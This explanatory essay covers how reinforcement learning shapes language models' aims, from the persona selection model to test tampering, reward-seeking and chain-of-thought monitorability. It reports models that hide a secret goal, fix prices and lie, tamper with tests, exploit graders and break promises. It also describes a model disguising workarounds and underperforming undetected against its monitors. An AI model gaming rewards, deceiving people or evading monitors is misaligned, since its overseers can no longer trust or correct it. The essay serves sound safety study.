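*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. How a story continues depends on what its characters believe and want, so pretraining teaches the model to simulate real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. If this is right, we can predict much of an AI assistant's behaviour from the Assistant's personality.

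Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 99% probability to a well-meaning Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The malicious character would plant a security hole in a user's code 10% of the time, and the well-meaning one 0.1% of the time. A training example with a planted hole multiplies the odds of malice by 100, making the two characters about equally likely. A second example raises the probability of malice to about 99%.

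This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to say, in conversations unrelated to code, that it wanted to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A well-meaning Assistant would also comply with such a request, so the examples were no longer evidence of malice.

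Some readers objected that the theory could just as well have explained a model that stayed friendly, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones. Defenders reply that the security flaws in the training examples looked deliberate. They also point to a model that learned to use outdated bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states. That result is harder to dismiss, but predictions made before the experiments would be stronger evidence than explanations found afterwards.

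Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, one internal feature strongly controlled the bad behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. Simple classifiers detected emotional content equally well in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, although instruction tuning had rearranged how the models represented it.

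This evidence may be one-sided. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, so researchers would find more of them.

### Human text also contains bad aims

Even if the persona selection model is entirely correct, the selected persona may not have good aims, because human text contains many characters who make plans and deceive others, and many stories about AI systems that turn against people.

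Marks and colleagues describe a case in which someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the phrase with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide this from the user. Anthropic's training seems unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover, so the model had probably picked a plausible secret for an AI character. The prompt was largely responsible, because it implied that there was a secret. But Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training also sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

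Pursuing an entirely human aim can still cause harm. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximize its profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, both of which people have long done in business.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but points out that the training data contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its character would behave, and the result might not be what people would want on reflection. This problem would remain even if reinforcement learning only sharpens a model. Just by becoming more reliable at familiar steps, as in the twenty-step example, a model could gain powers that no human character has had, and human text would be a poor guide to how a decent person would use them.

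### When reinforcement learning outgrows pretraining

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant's personality to explain most of an AI assistant's behaviour. One resembles the sharpening-only claim: post-training may mainly elicit abilities that the model already has. The less a model learns during reinforcement learning, the more of its behaviour they expect the Assistant to explain. They say that researchers have a very poor understanding of how much post-training does beyond eliciting existing abilities. They cite one study that supports the elicitation view, in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, and another that counts against it, in which small pretrained models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles.

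Their other reason is that a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily do well in training by adapting one of those simulated people. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses instead of producing new limbs. This reason doesn't depend on the sharpening-only claim. The Assistant might learn macros, or how to call a software tool, just as a person can learn a new skill without becoming someone else. So evidence that RLVR teaches new skills does not by itself show that it creates new aims.

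Much more reinforcement learning could weaken both the argument from elicitation and the argument from reuse. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without a human character behind it. Marks and colleagues expect the argument from elicitation to weaken as post-training grows. They are less sure that the argument from reuse will weaken, though it might fail if models had to do things unlike anything people do, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. Their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. They find it plausible that it will stay useful, but also that it won't.

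The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens when developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. In AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, training on long tasks gradually distorts the Assistant. It might, for example, stop counting convenient falsehoods as dishonest, or start pursuing intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, for their own sake. Kokotajlo thinks of the result as still the same Assistant, but he expects this description to become increasingly misleading as the model becomes less like a text predictor.

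One counter-argument is that we should compare the two kinds of training by the number of tasks on which the model gets feedback, not by compute. Pretraining gives feedback on every predicted token, whereas reinforcement learning may give one reward per thousand tokens. At that rate, the model would have to process a thousand times as many tokens in reinforcement learning as in pretraining to get feedback the same number of times. Reinforcement learning would then account for 99.9% of all tokens, or 99.99% if responses averaged 10,000 tokens.

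The person who proposed this comparison thinks it probably overstates the case, and others point out that each verdict changes the probability of every token in the response. The comparison is also a better argument about what a model knows than about what it aims for. A model needs a lot of information to learn chemistry but very little to select among characters it already knows, so pretraining could supply nearly all of its knowledge while a relatively small amount of feedback determines what it uses that knowledge for. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of code changed how the model behaved in general, fits this picture.

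Byrnes expects imitation to stop being reassuring for a different reason. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, trying to make the kind of scientific and technological progress humanity has made. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seemed right would let errors build up, so he argues that the choice would have to depend on what the ideas achieve. Over the centuries, this selection would replace the influence of human text.

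A commenter replied that human inventors also choose ideas by their results, and that social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might copy both the inventiveness and the restraint. Byrnes doubts that a model could imitate people that well. He thinks it can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to use it on an unfamiliar subject. This disagreement is partly about the question of the earlier sections. If models need feedback on outcomes to go far beyond their base models, then the further they go, the less we can infer about what guides them from the human text they first learned from.

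### What the verifier selects

RLVR rewards responses that the verifier accepts, even when they aren't what the people who built it intended, so the reassuring argument is wrong to treat selection as neutral. For example, a response that changes the tests so that a broken program passes can earn the same reward as one that fixes the bug.

Suppose a base model tampers with the tests in one response out of 10,000, and tampering always works. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, one ideal round of training with w = 1,000 raises the tampering rate to 9%, and a second round raises it to 99%.

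If the model instead solves a problem honestly half the time, the first round doubles the tampering rate to 0.02%. The rate then stays there because nearly every response now passes, and almost all of them are honest. Tampering therefore spreads most easily on problems that are too hard for the model or that have no honest solution.

Tampering can also spread across problems, since it is a habit rather than the answer to one question. The 200-step run by Cheng and colleagues sampled about 1.6 million responses, so a habit that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 responses would appear about 160 times. A correct solution to one particular problem had only about 34 chances to appear.

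Suppose the model trains on one set of new problems after another, and that the habit of tampering carries over to each new set but the learned answers do not. Honest work succeeds half the time at the start of each set, while tampering always succeeds, so each set roughly doubles the odds of tampering. After 14 sets, the model tampers in 62% of its responses. Even a habit that raises the success rate from 50% to 51% would reach half of all responses after about 470 sets. Real habits carry over less completely, which would slow this growth, and a verifier that caught tampering would reverse it.

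The same calculation applies to good habits, such as checking one's work. It holds even if the model doesn't want a reward or know that there is one.

### Learning to exploit flaws

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether models develop such habits without being told to. The researchers built four training environments, each with a different flaw. One let a model earn reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. The other three let it earn reward by copying text to raise an automatic score, claiming too often that its answers were correct, or changing an exposed score field.

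The models often learned to exploit the flaws. In some cases their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only that performance would have missed the problem. Models trained to imitate one that had learned these exploits acquired them too. In several cases, the exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had learned them by imitation.

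The tricks also transferred to other situations, but only in ways the researchers call "structured but limited". This is weak evidence that the models learned a general aim of getting as much reward as possible, because we would expect no transfer at all if they had learned only separate tricks. The evidence is weak because a model with that general aim, having exploited one flaw, would be expected to exploit most others it could recognize. The researchers built the flaws in deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary training environments contain them.

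Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the general aim more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They distinguished behaviour that happens to earn reward from reward-seeking, which is behaviour that depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to tell them apart.

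To do this, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, while the other copy would learn the reverse. If each copy wrote in the style it had learned the grader preferred, it was acting on its beliefs about the grader. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

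Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four tests they examined most closely, and the results were mixed in the other two.

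In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. After reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The documents may have done more than change beliefs about the grader, since both versions made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before reading them. But such an effect can't easily explain why the gap between the versions grew so much during training.

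The size of the effect also depends on the model. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. In a test of one coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

Companies add safety and character training before they release a model, and it is unclear how much of this shift remains afterwards. One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, guesses that reward-focused motives currently overpower character training at every company.

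The o3 results are a problem for the reassuring argument, because they suggest that reinforcement learning can change whose wishes a model follows, whether or not it expands what the model can do. They are less of a problem for the persona selection model, because training may simply have made the Assistant more like a familiar human character, the student who writes whatever the examiner wants to read.

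### Steady pursuit without a new objective

A system's behaviour counts as steadily pursuing an outcome if it keeps bringing the outcome about as circumstances change. A learned optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, must also search through options and score them against an objective it represents internally. RLVR can produce the behaviour without creating a new internal objective.

Suppose that, after RLVR, a coding model almost always keeps working until the tests pass. It might be following a large collection of habits, such as reading the error message, changing the line it mentions and running the tests again. It might be simulating an engineer who wants the program to work, a character it could already write before RLVR. Or it might be comparing different changes and choosing the one most likely to satisfy the grader. An observer might not be able to tell these possibilities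 apart on ordinary programming tasks.

Marks and colleagues describe another possibility, in which training teaches the model a simple mechanism for choosing which character to simulate. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The model could learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

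Deception can arise in the same way. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A company trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies. It could also learn to answer usually as Alice, but as Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so neither character lies, but the user still gets a misleading answer every time.

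Sharpening could make a model into something close to a learned optimizer. A base model can write a character who lists several plans, compares them with a goal and picks the best. If it does this in one response out of a hundred, it is an optimizer only occasionally, and only for the length of that response. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes this character appear in nearly every response, the model will search for ways to reach the goal nearly all the time. Even if the sharpening-only claim is true, it shows at most that the objective and the search method came from human text, and it leaves open whether the trained model is an optimizer.

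### Telling steady pursuit from a learned optimizer

We could test what the coding model learned by giving it unfamiliar problems, as in the earlier test of recall against search, and blocking its usual methods while leaving another way to make the program work. A model that searches should find the other way more often than one that relies on habits, and should improve when it has more tokens to think with.

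We could separately change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. The table shows what we would expect from three versions of the coding model.

| What the model learned | Its usual methods stop working | It learns that the grader no longer cares whether the program works |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that usually make the tests pass | Mostly fails | Carries on as before |
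| To simulate an engineer who wants the program to work | Looks for another method | Still tries to make the program work |
| To search for whatever satisfies the grader | Looks for another method | Does what the grader now wants |

The middle column is evidence about whether the model searches, and the last column is evidence about what it searches for. Neither can show whether the objective is new or inherited. The simulated engineer might be a learned optimizer with an inherited objective. A model that searches for what satisfies the grader might be one too, if it is simulating an eager student.

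Evidence from inside the network could help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. To show that the model also uses this representation to score options, researchers would need evidence like that from the chess network Leela, where disturbing the representation of a future move changed the move Leela chose now. They would also want to replace the represented objective with another. If the model then planned sensibly for the new objective across many unrelated tasks, its behaviour would be hard to explain as a set of habits.

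To find out whether the objective is new, researchers would have to look for it in the base model. They could prompt the base model to write a character with the same aim and check whether the same internal features become active. Marks and colleagues report one comparison in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to things like refusals and chat format. But that small share could still include an important feature, and an old feature could take on a new role.

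Some results remain hard to interpret even with the base model for comparison. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a harmless probability problem or with poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model usually gave both results about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected the model's prediction about a coin that the Assistant didn't control. This could mean that the network itself had acquired those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits had leaked into the other characters the network writes.

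These explanations would be easier to tell apart in an open model with known pretraining data. Researchers could run the same tests on the base model and at many points during RLVR. If the model began to redirect its plans when its beliefs about the grader changed, and no prompt could get the base model to do the same, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had created a new objective. If the right prompt produced the same behaviour in the base model, through the same features, it would be more likely that RLVR had only made permanent a character the base model could already produce.

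## What the claim implies for forecasts and safety tests

Three conclusions about forecasts and safety go further than the sharpening-only claim supports. The first is that a developer could sample the base model before training to learn what RLVR might bring out, since RLVR never adds abilities the base model lacks. The second is that RLVR is fairly harmless, because it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. The third is that a trained model will probably keep its readable reasoning and earlier safety training, because it stays close to its base.

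### Forecasting from the base model

To make a forecast, a tester chooses a set of tasks, samples the base model many times on each, and checks the responses with a verifier. The tasks with at least one success are the ones that training could make reliable. If the sharpening-only claim is right, further training can raise the current model's single-attempt success rate (pass@1) no higher than the base model's pass@k at large k.

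Earlier results show that this forecast can be too high or too low. Yue and colleagues' trained model solved far fewer problems in one attempt than its base model had solved in 256. Abdulsalam and colleagues' trained model solved problems that its pretrained version had failed in 1,024 attempts. A base model's success is therefore good evidence that training could make an ability common, but a run of failures is weaker evidence that training couldn't.

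Rare successes also take many samples to find. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs about 3/p samples, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. If the model completes a task once in a million attempts, the tester needs about three million samples for that task alone, nearly twice as many as Cheng and colleagues drew in their whole training run.

The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behavior. If a tester draws 1,000 responses from the base model and finds no tampering with the tests, the true rate of tampering could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If tampering is the only way to earn the reward, one ideal round of training with w = 1,000 would raise a rate of 0.3% to 75%. To be 95% confident that the rate would stay below 1% after that round, the tester would need about 300,000 responses with no tampering.

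Large numbers of samples are useful only with a good verifier, and many dangerous abilities don't have one. For example, the only complete test of a weapon design is to build the weapon, so developers often use written questions instead. Some of these are multiple choice, and repeated sampling makes their results meaningless, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right answer 99% of the time.

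On long tasks, such as the earlier twenty-step example, the forecast can fail even with a perfect verifier. A tester who can check intermediate stages could start the model from a correct partial solution and sample each stage separately. If a task has three stages and the model completes each one 1% of the time, about 300 samples per stage would probably reveal all three abilities, compared with three million samples of the whole task. But somebody has to know the stages and supply the partial solutions, and the model may find another route the tester didn't think of.

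Developers don't treat their own tests as upper limits on what a model can do either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model the company released that September, calls the results a lower bound because more fine-tuning, better prompts or longer runs could bring out more capability.

### An early attempt with METR's tasks

After Yue and colleagues' paper appeared, one of its readers tried a rough version of this comparison on METR's software tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, then began doubling about every four. The reader wanted to know whether reinforcement learning explained the change. If it mainly made occasional successes reliable, the horizon should have grown more slowly when each model got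 eight attempts per task than with one.

With eight attempts, the horizon is the task length at which at least one attempt succeeds half the time. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, each attempt would succeed about 8% of the time.

The increase from GPT-4 to o1 looked slightly smaller on the redrawn graph, though the difference could have been noise, and Claude 3.7 did worse than o1. But the reader estimated that if reinforcement learning alone had driven the growth since 2023, pass@8 would have improved barely half as much as pass@1, and it improved more than that, possibly because o1 had a better base model than GPT-4. Reinforcement learning might also help more with larger models, or with longer tasks than the short problems in Yue and colleagues' tests.

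The reader called this a quick and dirty check. The graph included models that had set records at pass@1, when it should have included those that had set records at pass@8. The check also compared finished models with each other and never sampled their base models, so it can't show whether anyone could have predicted o1's abilities from its base model.

### Why reliability changes the risk

Suppose one system completes a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts and another completes it nine times in ten. With enough attempts, both will succeed, so a tester who measures pass@k at a very large k would see no difference between them. In practice, a system may get only a few attempts, because someone notices a failure and stops the system, or because the failure can't be undone.

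If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the attempts with probability q, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Chance that a failure ends the attempts (q) | Succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | Succeeds nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 90% |

An attacker who tests break-in methods on a private copy of some software is close to the top row. Failures use only computing time, nobody else sees them, and the attacker can tell when a method works. For this attacker, sharpening reduces the computing time needed for an attack that was already possible. An agent that attacks a live network is closer to the bottom rows, since a failed attempt may set off an alarm. So is an agent that moves money or deletes files, because it may not be able to reverse its first mistake.

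Reliability matters even more when one task depends on another. If a plan has ten tasks and allows one attempt at each, the reliable system completes it 35% of the time. The unreliable one completes it once in 10^30 attempts. A person could help the unreliable system finish by checking each result and restarting it after every failure, but would then be doing much of the work.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that could exploit the same flaws only once in a thousand attempts, and needed a person to pick out the successful one, would not meet that description.

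Training can also make safe behaviour more reliable, and this benefit can be just as easy to underestimate. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions for the model in outside text, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and its successor, Astra, resisted 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Sol would resist a hundred in a row only 2% of the time and Astra 81%. Real attacks vary in strength, so these figures are only illustrative, but a gain of under four percentage points could matter a great deal to someone whose agent reads thousands of web pages.

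Developers can't justify skipping a safety test after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) just because the model can solve the same tasks as before when given enough attempts. They also need to know how often it succeeds on the first attempt and what it would lose if an attempt failed.

### What a drift penalty does for safety

The drift penalty used in some RLVR runs might also protect the starting model's safety training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out mathematically when it would.

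In their account, a model first chooses a path, meaning a general pattern for its response, and then writes the tokens. They assume that each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of success and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. At the ideal optimum, training multiplies each path's probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales, much as in the earlier formula for responses. The share of safe responses then changes by

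Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance in the numerator and E[w], the average of w, are both calculated over the starting model's paths. The covariance is positive if successful paths tend to be safer than others and negative if they tend to be less safe. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero, so training leaves safety unchanged, however much the success rate rises.

But success and safety may not be independent. Suppose the starting model solves a task in 1% of its responses, and 99% of the failures are safe but only half of the successes are, because the other half get the answer by breaking into a protected system. Before training, 98.5% of responses are safe. After one ideal round with w = 1,000 for success and 1 for failure, 91% of responses are successful and 54% are safe.

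Cho and colleagues also prove that in cases like this, the safe share can't change by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. In the example, this limit is about 9, which rules nothing out because no share can change by more than 1.

The paper's own training runs used a β of 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At 0.001, w for a sure success would be e^1000, so the penalty would barely restrain an ideal learner. If each path always succeeded or always failed, the limit would drop below 1 only on tasks the starting model already solved more than half the time. Real runs stop far short of the optimum, so short training may have done more than the penalty to protect these models.

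To test the theory, Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on five sets of harmful requests. One automatic judge rated each response from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, and another marked it as harmful or not. On average, the ratings hardly changed and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models trained to imitate written reasoning instead of with RLVR, the share rose by about 25 percentage points.

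The average is less reassuring than it looks because the fall came mainly from two trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had little safety to lose. Before RLVR, it gave harmful responses to 63% of the largest set. On the same set, the share of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest of the starting models and the kind whose safety training a developer would most want to preserve.

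The comparison with imitation is also uneven. RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 only from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the models trained by imitation reached 53% and 60%. Part of the reason RLVR changed safety less may be that it changed the model less. The safety tests measured only how models respond to harmful requests, so they don't show whether training made a model more willing to tamper with tests or please a grader.

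### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A developer who can read a model's chain of thought may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, calls this a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems. The paper gives two reasons why it works. Transformers have to write out intermediate results on difficult tasks, and models have trouble leaving information out of their reasoning even when told to.

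If RLVR only sharpens, it seems unlikely to stop a model from reasoning in ordinary language. It would make some kinds of human-like reasoning more common, and under the persona selection model it would refine a character who already thinks in ordinary language.

Early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a second model could work out what a reasoning model had done, for example whether it had relied on a hint. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

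OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra was otherwise better aligned than Sol, and it found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

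The system card also reports a decline when nobody asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of it to shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needed. Astra's wording was also sometimes less revealing. In an impossible coding task, Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code cleanup. Monitors were much better at catching sabotage when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

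Less readable reasoning also makes ability tests harder to trust, because a model might do badly on purpose without its reasoning revealing it. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

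Sampling from the base model might provide a partial check for deliberate failure. If a trained model keeps failing tasks that its base model sometimes solves, testers would have reason to look more closely. They couldn't assume the failures were deliberate, however, because RLVR can also make a model lose abilities by accident, as it did with ProRL.

### What made Astra harder to monitor

The evidence doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause. The strongest sign that it contributed comes from Korbak, an OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in the LessWrong essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. He says Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. According to the essay, an OpenAI paper from March 2026 found that reinforcement learning reduced such control. So the effect of reinforcement learning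 varies, and something else about Astra or its training must have changed.

OpenAI says the increase in control came with a greater ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems about 31 minutes long this way, compared with under four minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

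Better pretraining could explain part of this ability, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), notes in *An Alien Mind*. He adds that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. That supervision can put indirect pressure on the chain of thought even if no grader scores it.

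Astra's architecture also changed to use recurrent depth, which lets it run text through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. This adds to the opaque serial depth described earlier, whereas RLVR alone does not. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI is confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in control, and Pachocki has said that the network's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* is less confident, because the decline was larger than earlier trends would suggest and OpenAI's explanation may not account for all of it.

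Comparing Astra with Sol can't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work each contributed to the differences between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to all three together, and outsiders can't examine versions that differ in only one.

Even if reinforcement learning were the cause, this would not refute the sharpening-only claim, because the base model could already write the responses that training makes more common. Suppose a base model writes out its reasoning in full 90% of the time and tersely 10% of the time, with equal accuracy. If a token limit cuts off half of the full responses, the terse ones earn a reward twice as often. If the terse style spreads in the same way as the tampering habit described earlier, each new set of problems roughly doubles the odds of a terse response. After five sets, 78% of responses are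 terse, which leaves a monitor much less reasoning to read.
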